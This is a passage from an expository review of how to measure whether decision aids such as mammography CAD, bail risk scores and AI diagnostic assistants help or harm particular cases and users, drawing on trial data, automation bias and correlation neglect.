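Causal forests, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed, use "honest" splitting to avoid this. Each tree in the forest is built in these steps:

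1. Draw a random part of the data and divide it in two.
2. Use one half to choose splits, such as marked or unmarked, that separate cases with different effects.
3. Sort the other half into the resulting groups, and estimate the aid's effect in each group from those data alone.

The forest averages thousands of such trees. It estimates a conditional effect, with an approximate confidence interval, for any combination of measured features. It needs random assignment of the aid, or enough recorded information to make up for the lack of randomization, and usually many cases. Like any conditional effect, the estimate can hide opposite effects on cases with the same measured features.

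Forests can also perform poorly when there are many features and few cases. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore proposed a method that works even if the predictions are bad. An analyst trains any machine-learning model on one part of the data to predict who benefits, sorts the remaining cases into groups, often fifths, by predicted benefit, and measures the actual effect in each group. If the model has learned only noise, the groups should show similar effects. The analyst can also compare the features of the groups that gain most and least. Because the results depend on how the data were divided, the analyst repeats the process with many different splits and reports the median.

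Cross-fitting is a related way to use all the data. The analyst divides the data into parts, makes predictions for each part with a model trained on the others, and combines the results. For the invented cases, the analyst could train a model on A and C, where the marked cancer gained and the unmarked one lost. The model would correctly predict that B gains and D loses; B gains 10 points and D loses 20. A model trained on B and D would correctly predict a gain for A and a loss for C. Over both rounds, the cases predicted to gain do so by an average of 15 points, and those predicted to lose do so by the same amount.

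The analyst here divides the data by case, so no cancer appears in both training and testing. If the analyst had divided the data by reading, the model could have learned that readers do badly on D with the aid, which would be useless for a new patient. For the same reason, predictions about new readers must be tested on readers left out of training, as in Yu and colleagues' test of radiologists' experience.

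### Which features may define groups?

All these methods need groups defined by something the aid can't change, such as age, tissue density or a reader's years of experience. The software's output also qualifies if researchers run the software on every case, including those where the reader doesn't see the result. The true diagnosis can be used for analysis too, although a clinic can't use it to decide when to switch the aid on.

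Features that the aid can affect don't qualify. Grouping the invented pairs by whether the aided decision was right is an extreme example. Of the 120 pairs that were right with the aid, 90 were right without it, so the aid seems to raise accuracy by 25 percentage points. Of the 40 that were wrong with the aid, 30 were right without it, so the aid seems to lower accuracy by 75 points. An aid that did nothing would produce the same figures if readers were right 75% of the time and their readings were independent. The apparent effects come from defining the groups by the result of the aided decision.

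*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly sorts 191 questions by whether the AI's suggestions and the majority of the aided participants were right. It uses these groups to look for explanations, such as people noticing malicious intentions that the AI missed. That is a sensible use of such groups, but they can't be used to measure how much the AI helped.

The problem is less obvious with features like confidence or reading time. Suppose an analyst looks only at cases where readers felt unsure. If the aid reassures readers about the easier cases, the cases they still feel unsure about will be harder than those they feel unsure about without the aid. Accuracy on the "unsure" cases would then be lower with the aid even if it hadn't changed any decisions. Researchers can avoid this by recording confidence in both conditions before showing the aid.

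### Randomising whether the advice is shown

Outside the laboratory, a person usually decides each case only once, so there are no pairs of decisions to compare. The true outcome may also be unknown for some cases. A judge who keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. This is called the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

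Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) that researchers can still measure the effect of advice if they randomize, case by case, whether the decision-maker sees it. They count a decision as right or wrong according to what would have happened if the person had been released.

A variation on the invented example shows why this works. Suppose two groups each contain 160 women with cancer and 160 without, and researchers follow up only the women who are not recalled.

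| Women not recalled | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| With cancer | 40 | 40 |
| Without cancer | 128 | 120 |

The number of missed cancers is the same. The researchers don't know how many of the recalled women were healthy, but random assignment makes the total number of healthy women about equal in the two groups. If eight fewer healthy women were sent home with the aid, about eight more must have been recalled. In general, if a false alarm costs ℓ times as much as a miss:

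change in cost per case = change in share missed − ℓ × change in share correctly sent home

The researchers can calculate the same quantities separately for marked and unmarked cases. The method requires that the advice affthe outcome only through the decision. If a judge told defendants their risk scores and this changed their behaviour, the comparison would be invalid.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also ask how well the software would do if it made the decisions alone. The trial had no group in which it did, so the answer is usually a range. When the judge didn't release someone the software would have released, nobody knows what that person would have done if released. The range is therefore narrower when the judge and the software agree more often.

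They applied the method to 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. They present the results as an illustration because the data were interim.

The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when it was shown (standard error 2.0). But the overall error rate, missed risks and unnecessary bail did not change significantly, either across all cases or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. The advice seems to have changed some decisions without making them noticeably better or worse overall.

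The formula on its own would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did. The judge was clearly preferable if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. For smaller ratios, the data were inconclusive.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the cases in which showing the advice helps. The best rule they considered was to show it only when the violence warning was on and the other two scores were fairly high. This would cut the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the advice. Even if that gain is real, it gives little reason to think that large benefits at some values of these three scores were offsetting large harms at others. The effect could still vary with other factors.

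### When the effect changes with use

One weakness of randomising case by case is that a judge who sees the advice in one case may learn from it and decide the next case differently, even without advice. Earlier work on the same trial tested for this carry-over and found none, but reported that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, recommend separating four effects. Suppose readers' accuracy on cancers like D after a year depends on their history with the aid:

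| History | Today | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the aid | Without it | 70% |
| Never had the aid | With it | 60% |
| Always had the aid | With it | 50% |
| Always had the aid | Without it | 65% |

- The **immediate effect** is the change on first using the aid: 60 − 70 = −10 points.
- The **habituation effect** is the further change from having used it all along: 50 − 60 = −10 points.
- The **global effect** compares always having the aid with never having it: 50 − 70 = −20 points, the sum of the other two.
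- The **skilling effect** is what remains when the aid is taken away: 65 − 70 = −5 points, a sign of lost skill.

Knowing the parts helps in choosing a remedy. If an aid harms decisions at first but the habituation effect is positive, users may only need practice before they work on real cases. If the aid helps at first and the benefit fades, users may be trusting it too much or starting to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which.

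A trial that switches the aid on and off at random can give a wrong estimate of the global effect, because nobody in it gets used to having the aid all the time. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people become steadily more inclined to follow the software. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time, seeing its advice makes people 20 points more likely to agree with it right away, and constant use gradually adds as much as 20 points more. In the long run, the aid would raise accuracy by 24 points, but a long trial that showed the advice in half the cases would give an estimate of 18. If people instead grow tired of false alarms, such a trial overestimates the benefit, because they see fewer false alarms than they would in everyday use.

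Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns people to always have the aid, never have it, start at different times or stop at different times. Comparing people who have just started with people who haven't started yet gives the immediate effect. Comparing people who have just stopped with people who never started gives the skilling effect.

This design needs many participants. In the paper's simulations of growing reliance, it needed at least 175 to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when habits changed strongly, and about 3,700 when they changed weakly. The median trial in the paper's review had 89. If only the global effect matters, it is more efficient to give the aid to half the participants throughout and to the others not at all.

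### How often do studies look for variation?

That review covered 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. In all of them, some participants used the aid more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with use or persisted after its removal. The figure is approximate because an AI tool searched for papers, screened them, and extracted their details, which a single reviewer then checked. The reviewer corrected the tool's entry on repeated exposure for 36 trials.

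The evidence on variation between users is more informal. Floyd (2026) couldn't find a published count, so he or she made one from 255 abstracts on AI-assisted colonoscopy in *The Average Is Nobody's Result*. Only 21 reported the AI's effect separately for different groups of doctors, and none of those reported a test of whether the groups differed. This is one blogger's count, and abstracts leave out many analyses that appear in the full papers. Floyd also took a random sample of 20 studies whose abstracts gave only an average. Floyd could open the full text of nine, and none of those reported results by type of doctor.

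Floyd suggests that reporting standards contribute to the gap. Under CONSORT-AI, the guideline for reporting trials of AI, researchers should describe the expertise that users need and are encouraged to look at performance across groups of patients. According to Floyd, the guideline has no item on reporting results by group of users.

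## Why might an aid make some decisions worse?

The designers of CAD for mammography intended readers to examine the films alone and then check any areas the software had marked. If readers worked exactly this way, the prompts could only add to the features they considered, and so could never cause a missed cancer. To explain harm, we need to know how the software's output changes the reader's own searching or judgement.

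Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, doubt that readers follow the intended procedure. Readers may not search and judge in two separate steps, and they may judge a feature differently once the software has marked it. Strigini and colleagues therefore propose a model in which the software's prompts can influence the reader in any way.

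### How software errors become missed cancers

The model treats the reader and the software as two parts of one system, as an engineer would treat two components of a machine. It divides cancers into classes, such as easy and hard. For each class x:

- p(x) is the share of all cancers that belong to the class
- m(x) is the probability that the software fails to mark the cancer correctly
- r(x) is the probability that the reader misses the cancer when the software is right
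- w(x) is the probability that the reader misses it when the software is wrong

Within a class, the reader misses a share (1 − m)r + mw of the cancers, which equals r + m(w − r). The difference w − r is the increase in the reader's failures when the software fails, and Strigini and colleagues call it t(x). Adding up the classes gives:

probability of missing a cancer = Σ p(x)[r(x) + m(x)t(x)]

Their example uses invented figures of a realistic size.

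| Cancers | Share in everyday screening | Software fails (m) | Reader misses, software wrong (w) | Reader misses, software right (r) | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% | 4 points |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

Readers miss 14.3% of the easy cancers and 60.5% of the hard ones, and 18.9% overall. If the developers cut the software's failures tenfold on the easy cancers, the overall miss rate would fall only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on the hard ones would lower it to 17.1%.

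The better choice corrects fewer software failures, about 3.7 per 100 cancers compared with 5.7 for the other choice. It is still better because a software failure raises the reader's chance of missing a hard cancer by 50 percentage points, but an easy one by only 4.

Average figures for the software and the reader can't reveal this. For any two quantities, the average of their product equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Applying this to m and t gives:

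probability of missing a cancer = average r + (average m × average t) + cov(m, t)

In the example, the averages of r, m and t are 0.166, 0.104 and 0.086. Without the covariance, the formula would give a miss rate of 0.175. The covariance adds 0.014 because the software fails most often on the cancers where its failures matter most.

Even if the software never failed, readers would still miss about one cancer in six (the 0.166) if they worked as they do now. But they might well change how they work. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers could become less attentive as the software improved, which would change r and w too.

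### Does a high t(x) show that the software influenced the reader?

The quantity t(x) compares two groups of aided decisions, so it doesn't measure harm, which depends on how readers would do without the aid. Suppose readers without CAD would miss 90% of the hard cancers in the example. Then correct prompts reduce the miss rate by 50 points and wrong ones do no harm. If readers would miss only 40% without CAD, correct prompts don't help and wrong ones raise the miss rate by 50 points. The value of t is 50 points in both cases. It can also be zero when CAD does harm, for example if readers ignore the prompts but still find them distracting.

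Strigini and colleagues also warn that t(x) may be high because readers and software find the same cases difficult. In a class where half the cancers are plain and half are faint, readers might miss 10% of the plain ones and 90% of the faint ones whatever the software does, and the software might fail at the same rates. Readers would then miss 82% of the cancers the software fails on, which are mostly faint, and 18% of those it succeeds on, which are mostly plain. So t would be 64 percentage points even though the software has no influence on the readers.

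Real data can have the same problem. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight readers used CAD on about 10,000 sets of films from British screening, including films from 315 women whose cancer was diagnosed at that screening or later. Readers recalled 82% of the women whose cancer had a correct prompt and 15% of those whose cancer did not, which corresponds to a t of about 66 points.

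Much of this gap probably comes from differences in how visible the cancers were. The software correctly marked 94% of the cancers found at the original screening, but only 17% of those diagnosed later, some of which may have left no visible trace on the earlier films. Gilbert and colleagues took the opposite view of the 15%, arguing that these 29 recalls showed that missing prompts had not misled the readers. But the recalls show only that a missing prompt doesn't always prevent a recall. Without CAD, the same readers might have recalled more of these women.

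A better test changes the prompts but keeps the images the same. Alberdi and colleagues describe such an experiment by Bin Zheng's team in their handbook chapter. Seven radiologists read digitised mammograms under five conditions, one without prompts and four with different rates of missed cancers and false prompts. When the prompts were less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in the areas without prompts. Shared difficulty can't explain this, because the cancers were equally hard to see in every condition.

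### How could the software's output mislead a reader?

Psychologists studying pilots in a flight simulator introduced the term "automation bias" for errors that people make with an aid but would not have made without it. In later experiments, students monitored a simulated aircraft system using an imperfect automated tool and other instruments that they knew to be completely reliable. Many followed the tool even when the instruments contradicted it.

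An error of commission is following a wrong instruction or alert, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt. An error of omission is failing to act because the aid gave no alert. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, concentrate on omissions and set out the ways they could arise, including some that have little to do with following the software.

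The simplest possibility is that readers take the absence of a prompt as reassurance that a case is normal, and may then end their search early. They may also shorten their search before seeing any output, because they know the software will check the film afterwards. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, call this a safety-net effect.

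A missing prompt can also affect the reader's decision after they have found the cancer. Many signs on a mammogram are ambiguous, and a reader who is unsure may dismiss one because the software didn't mark it. The device's label warned against this. However, researchers who observed readers at work saw them use the detection tool to help with diagnosis, treating missing prompts as evidence against a recall and prompts as evidence for one. One reader said of a difficult case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

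A subtler change affects the threshold for recall. A reader working alone might recall a doubtful case to be safe. With CAD, the same reader might provisionally decide against recall, knowing that a prompt could still change that decision. If the software then misses a cancer, the reader does not recall the woman. The reader has not reversed a decision because the software gave no prompt, and has broken no rule, which is why Alberdi and colleagues think that instructions alone may not prevent this.

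False prompts can cause harm in another way, by taking time and attention away from the rest of the film. In one evaluation, the software placed an average of about two prompts on each case, and readers often try to work out why each one is there. False prompts may also teach readers to dismiss prompts, so that they overlook a correct one among several obviously false ones.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern across cases. The last row of this table concerns a more general error in combining evidence.

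| Mechanism | Cases that should get worse | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Silence read as reassurance | Cancers on films with no prompts | Fewer needless recalls of unmarked normal cases |
| Shortened search | Cancers outside the marked areas, especially those that take a long time to find | The reader's eyes cover less of the image |
| Doubtful sign reinterpreted | Ambiguous cancers that the software didn't mark | The reader looks at the cancer but doesn't recall the woman |
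| Raised threshold for recall | The same ambiguous cancers | Fewer provisional recalls, even before any prompts appear |
| Distraction by false prompts | Cancers on films with many false prompts, including correctly marked cancers | Longer reading times |
| Treating the aid's evidence as independent | Cases where the same evidence misleads the user and the aid | Too much confidence when the two agree |

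### Counting the same evidence twice

If a doctor and an AI system both flag the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings. A user who overlooks this makes an error called correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this error makes an aid harmful.

In their model, the user estimates an unknown number and tries to keep the average squared error small. Precision, defined as one divided by the variance, measures the strength of evidence. Let S be the precision of everything the user knows without the AI, and let τ be the precision of the AI's evidence. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the user already has. The average squared errors are:

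- without the AI: 1/S
- with the AI, if the user treats its evidence as independent: 1/(S + τ) + 2λτ/(S + τ)²

The first term in the second line is the error the user would have if the evidence really were independent. The other term is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the two lines shows that the AI helps only if

τ > (2λ − 1)S

If less than half of the AI's evidence is redundant, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps. If more than half is redundant, a weak AI increases the user's error. For example, suppose S is 2, half of it from evidence about the particular case, τ is 0.5 and λ is 0.75. The error is then 0.50 without the AI and 0.52 with it. A user who allowed correctly for the overlap would reduce the error to 0.49, so the AI does contain useful information, and the harm comes entirely from giving it too much weight.

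An aid can therefore do harm even if its output is informative and the user pays full attention. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment with radiologists as evidence that people make this error. Their formula concerns squared errors in numerical estimates, so it can't predict how many cancers a reader would miss. But the same reasoning could apply to a faint cancer. Poor contrast may keep both the software and the reader from recognising it, and the reader may then treat the lack of a warning from the software as independent evidence that no cancer is there.

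### Two experiments with many missed cancers

The mammography trial contained too few software misses to study their effects closely. Each set of cases had just one or two cancers that the software left unmarked. A follow-up study, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), used a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked 11 only in the wrong places, and left 9 unmarked.

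Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged these cases with CAD. The researchers didn't tell them that the software would now miss far more cancers. The original aim was only to measure how often readers failed when the software did, so the study included no readings without CAD. Average sensitivity was only 52%, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the software or the difficulty of the cases had caused this.

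They therefore recruited another 19 readers, 11 of whom had taken part in the trial, to judge the same cases without CAD. Average sensitivity in this group was 68%.

| Cases | Number | Right with CAD | Right without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Unmarked cancers | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
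| Normal cases with false prompts | 12 | 92% | 87% | +5 points |
| Unmarked normal cases | 18 | 94% | 88% | +6 points |

The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The groups had similar experience, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. Such differences could account for part of the 16-point gap in average sensitivity.

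A general difference between the groups should affect all the cancers, including those the software marked correctly. On those, the group with CAD did 9 points worse, although this difference was not statistically significant. If we take 9 points as the general difference, the group with CAD lost a further 4 points on the wrongly marked cancers and 16 on the unmarked ones. This suggests that having no prompt does more harm than having one in the wrong place.

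The size of that extra loss depends on the scale, however. The group with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, including healthy ones, so these readers may have been more reluctant to recall women in general. One way to check is to compare the odds of a recall, meaning recalls divided by non-recalls. For correctly marked cancers, the odds were 90 to 10 without CAD and 81 to 19 with it, which is roughly half. The odds were also roughly halved in both groups of normal cases and among the wrongly marked cancers. The same halving for unmarked cancers would take sensitivity from 46% to 30%. The actual figure was 21%, so on this scale only about 9 of the 25 points lost are specific to cancers that CAD left unmarked.

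Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers from the second study reviewed the films knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six cancers were probably invisible. Four of these were unmarked and two were wrongly marked. Excluding these six cancers, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without. It was 33% with CAD and 54% without for the five remaining unmarked cancers, and 55% with CAD and 67% without for the nine remaining wrongly marked ones.

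The published percentages imply that readers recalled the four invisible, unmarked cancers about a third of the time without CAD and about 6% of the time with it. If the cancers were invisible, the unaided readers must have been reacting to something else on the films, so that part of the difference doesn't show that the absence of a CAD mark made anyone overlook a visible cancer.

Among the visible cancers, the loss is still largest for the unmarked ones, at 21 points. But halving the odds of recall would by itself lower their sensitivity from 54% to 37%, close to the observed 33%. The experiments are good evidence that the group with CAD recalled fewer cancers, but much weaker evidence that the absence of marks was the main reason. The general reluctance to recall could be an effect of CAD or a difference that existed beforehand.

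### Is it a mistake to rely on silence?

A calculation shows why a sensible reader might learn to trust the software when it marks nothing. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 80 of them have cancer, and the software marks nothing in 5% of the cancer cases and 36% of the normal cases. The 36% is the share that Gilbert and colleagues found.

| Films | With cancer | Without cancer | Chance of cancer |
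|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 4 | 3,571 | 1 in 894 |
| At least one prompt | 76 | 6,349 | 1 in 85 |
| All | 80 | 9,920 | 1 in 125 |

When the aid marks nothing on a film, the chance of cancer drops about sevenfold, but a prompt barely raises it because most films have prompts anyway. A reader with limited time could therefore find more cancers overall by spending less time on unmarked films, even if they missed one that a full search would have caught. Alberdi and colleagues call this normative reliance, meaning reliance based on sound reasoning about the evidence.

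Raising the threshold for recall can be sensible for similar reasons. Suppose a reader has chosen 50 women to recall, which is as many as the clinic can follow up. CAD prompts lead the reader to add ten more, three of whom have cancer, so the reader drops the ten least suspicious of the original 50, one of whom has cancer. The clinic finds two more cancers with the same number of appointments, but the woman with cancer who was dropped is worse off because of CAD.

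Such reliance is risky because a missing prompt is more informative in some cases than in others. In the original trial, the software was much less likely to mark a cancer correctly if readers also found it hard. A missing prompt is therefore fairly good evidence that there is no obvious cancer, but much poorer evidence that a faint sign is harmless. A reader who gives it the same weight in every case will make mistakes mostly on the difficult ones.

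The readers in the 2004 experiment also had outdated experience of the software. Cancers made up between 8% and 25% of the unmarked films in each set of the original trial, but a third in the new set. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting, although fewer cancers had correct prompts. The readers may have relied on the software as much as its performance in the original trial would have justified.

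"Over-reliance" and "complacency" therefore don't describe all these errors well. Both words suggest carelessness, and a manager who thinks readers are careless will probably respond with training or warnings. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers can make the same errors while distrusting the software. A reader who doubts it may still use its output to judge an ambiguous sign because they have nothing better to go on, and a reader worn out by false prompts isn't relying on it at all.

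The remedy also depends on why the aid makes a decision worse. Requiring readers to record a decision before seeing the computer's prompts might keep them from ending their search early. It would do little if the aid has raised their threshold for reporting a finding, and the extra step could add to the time pressure that causes other errors.

Telling readers to ignore silence completely also discards useful information. In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues suggest training readers to give silence roughly the right weight, though they question whether people can control such reactions. Experience may not teach this either, because readers learn most easily to recognise the software's mistakes in situations where they are reliable themselves and need the least help.

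The software's silence alone would not explain why the 2013 re-analysis found a large loss among the best readers on hard cancers but no clear change among the others. Suppose silence causes every reader to dismiss one in five of the hard cancers they would otherwise have recalled. The six best readers would recall 32% of the hard cancers instead of 40%, and the others 23% instead of 29%. These drops are similar, so if the difference in the re-analysis is real, the best readers must have reacted to the software differently.

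### Which explanations fit the evidence?

The original trial is better evidence on some of these questions, because the same readers judged the same cases with and without CAD. Needless recalls fell on unmarked normal cases, but not on normal cases with false prompts. If readers had become more reluctant to recall in general, both rates should have fallen, unless the false prompts raised the rate on the cases they marked. If readers were reassured when CAD marked nothing, the rate should have fallen only on the unmarked cases. Distraction by prompts can't easily explain changes on films that had none, although readers could still have been tired from dealing with earlier prompts.

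An earlier attempt to detect reassurance in the trial is less convincing. Alberdi and colleagues looked at normal cases on which readers had been unsure without CAD. With CAD, these readers moved towards the correct decision not to recall. But this shift could reflect regression to the mean, because the decisions were selected for the readers' initial uncertainty.

Readers also marked individual features on forms. Alberdi and colleagues distinguished between marking a feature at all and rating it as suspicious, which meant giving it a score of at least 3 out of 5.

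| Features | Change in marking with CAD | Change in rating as suspicious with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer features with a correct prompt | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Cancer features without one | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| Harmless features with a false prompt | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |

The bottom row shows that readers responded to CAD's prompts, so readers ignoring it can't explain why it had no average effect. They marked many more harmless features when these had prompts, and rated some as suspicious. They dismissed most of the others, which suggests that false prompts took up attention even when they didn't change the decision.

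The middle row is harder to interpret. Readers left more of the unprompted cancer features off the form altogether, rather than marking them as often but rating them less suspicious. They may never have seen these features. They may also have seen and dismissed them, since they had to mark only features that they thought might be cancer or needed further investigation. The form can therefore look the same whether a reader cut the search short or reinterpreted a feature.

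Eye tracking can separate the two by showing where people look. *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) used it in laboratory search tasks with 47 inexperienced observers. A news report on the study, *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, says the observers spent more time on marked areas and searched the rest less completely. They found more of the marked targets and fewer of the unmarked ones, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled out. This fits a shortened search well, although novices may depend on prompts more than trained readers do.

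Searching less is not always harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists using AI on mammograms also spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, but their accuracy improved. Whether this change improves accuracy depends on how many cancers lie outside the areas the software marks.

A small study of chest X-rays found the opposite change in searching. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 images with and without boxes around suspected abnormalities. With the boxes, the radiologists took an average of 4.9 seconds longer per image and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. However, they always read the images with boxes first, so they may have searched more because the images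 were new to them. The eye-tracking analysis also left out the images on which a shortened search would do harm, because it covered only those with a correctly placed box.

The same study's accuracy figures include 12 images that contained an abnormality but had no box. One radiologist got eight of these right without the aid and only two with it. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. The radiologist whose accuracy fell was also the fastest, spending about 5 seconds on a typical correctly marked image, while the others spent 13 to 15. Twelve images and three radiologists are too few to establish a general pattern, but an average over the three would hide how differently they used the boxes.

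In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) compared showing the prompts immediately with showing them only after participants had searched the image. Participants missed fewer targets overall when they searched first, and they raised no more false alarms. This suggests that at least part of the harm comes from prompts that guide the search from the start. It also counts against a large safety-net effect, since participants who searched carelessly because they relied on the later prompts should have missed more targets.

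Readers may recall fewer ambiguous, unmarked cancers because they have raised their threshold for recall, or because they reinterpret a doubtful sign when the software doesn't mark it. These explanations are still hard to tell apart, but recording a provisional decision before the prompts appear would help. If readers already recall fewer doubtful cases at that stage than on days without CAD, a missing prompt can't be the cause, because they haven't seen the software's output yet. If they change their minds only after seeing the output, the missing prompt is the more likely explanation.

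To test for correlation neglect, researchers would instead have to measure how confident readers were before and after seeing the software's output, and how often the reader and the software made the same errors. Readers who neglect this correlation should become too confident when the software agrees with them, particularly on the kinds of case that tend to mislead both.

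## Do recent AI aids harm some cases or users while helping others?

The CAD software in the mammography trial could only mark areas of a film. Newer aids estimate probabilities, suggest diagnoses or write out their reasoning, and some of them clearly improve average results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard double reading found 5.0, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Specificity was 98.5% with both methods.

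An average gain can include decisions that the AI made worse. Researchers have looked for such losses by asking whether the advice was right, what the user already knew, how skilled the user was and what kind of task it was.

### When the advice is wrong

An AI's real errors aren't spread randomly across cases. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave seven language models the admission records of 158 patients with nine rare blood diseases. The best model included the correct diagnosis in its ten suggestions for 70.3% of patients, but all seven did badly on the same four diseases. Researchers have published less about these four than about most of the others, so the models had less to learn from. Records of patients with these four diseases also contained fewer telltale keywords. The admitting physicians tended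 to struggle with the same patients as the models did. Their scores correlated with the models' at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the measure.

People will therefore often do worse when an AI is wrong than when it is right, even if they ignore it. How much we can learn about harm from a study depends on what the study compares.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong advice from a real AI, on different cases | How people perform when the AI fails | Whether they would have done as badly without it |
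| With and without the aid, on cases where a real AI is wrong | Whether the aid makes those cases worse | Whether wrong advice would do as much damage on ordinary cases |
| Right and wrong advice that researchers assign at random | How strongly advice influences people | Whether either kind is better than no advice |

A study could answer this question by randomly assigning each case correct advice, wrong advice or no advice. Each study below makes only some of these comparisons.

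The largest reported losses come from a study of nursing by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern about ten historical intensive-care patients on a ten-point scale. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the risk of an emergency, with AI notes pointing out relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by the researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

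These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients without AI. For example, if they rated emergencies 7 and other patients 4 on average, a loss of 100% would move a rating three points in the wrong direction. A typical emergency would then be rated no more concerning than a typical patient who was in no danger.

Difficulty can't easily explain these losses, because the algorithm struggled with cases that participants found easy without it. But the figures describe the extremes among only ten patients, so something else about two or three of them could have affected the size of the loss. The article also gives no confidence intervals. The AI's notes offered little protection against its wrong predictions. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants' judgement got much worse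 even when the notes didn't support the wrong prediction. The study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether nurses resisted wrong predictions better than students did.

A smaller study that Sánchez reviews found a similar loss when an AI gave no warning. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK judged 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. This agrees with the CAD experiments of 2004, but here the same readers worked under both conditions, so differences between groups of readers can't explain the drop. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so we can't infer from the result how often such losses occur in practice.

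### A trial with hidden advice

A randomised simulation in Spain shows how to measure what people would have done without wrong advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians questioned virtual patients in 260 spoken consultations. A language-model assistant processed every conversation, but the physician saw its suggestions in only 140, chosen at random. It also produced suggestions in the other 120, so the researchers could identify its errors in both groups.

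Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them 62.3% of the time without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where the suggestion was displayed and 19 of 47 where it was hidden. The adjusted difference is 17.0 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8. The 19 matches with hidden suggestions show that physicians often make the same error by themselves, so the 29 matches with the display can't all be attributed to the assistant.

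A physician who adopts a wrong suggestion might have made a different mistake without it, so these matches don't show how many physicians the assistant led away from a correct decision. We can estimate that number roughly from the published counts if we assume that a physician's first diagnosis and the assistant's suggestion matched whenever both were correct.

| Assistant's main suggestion | First diagnosis right, suggestion hidden | First diagnosis right, suggestion shown | Change |
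|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | +18 points |
| Wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) | −18 points |

By this estimate, the display helped about as much when the assistant was right as it hurt when the assistant was wrong. The average still rose because the assistant was right more often than wrong. If every consultation is treated as independent, the margins of error are about ±14 points for the gain and ±16 for the loss, but the true margins are probably wider because the same physicians and cases recur.

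The groups in each row aren't perfectly comparable either. The assistant also proposed questions to ask, and the patients' answers could change what it suggested next. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Even so, this is better evidence than a comparison without hidden suggestions, because it shows how physicians did when the same assistant failed but they couldn't see its suggestions.

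### Errors that researchers planted

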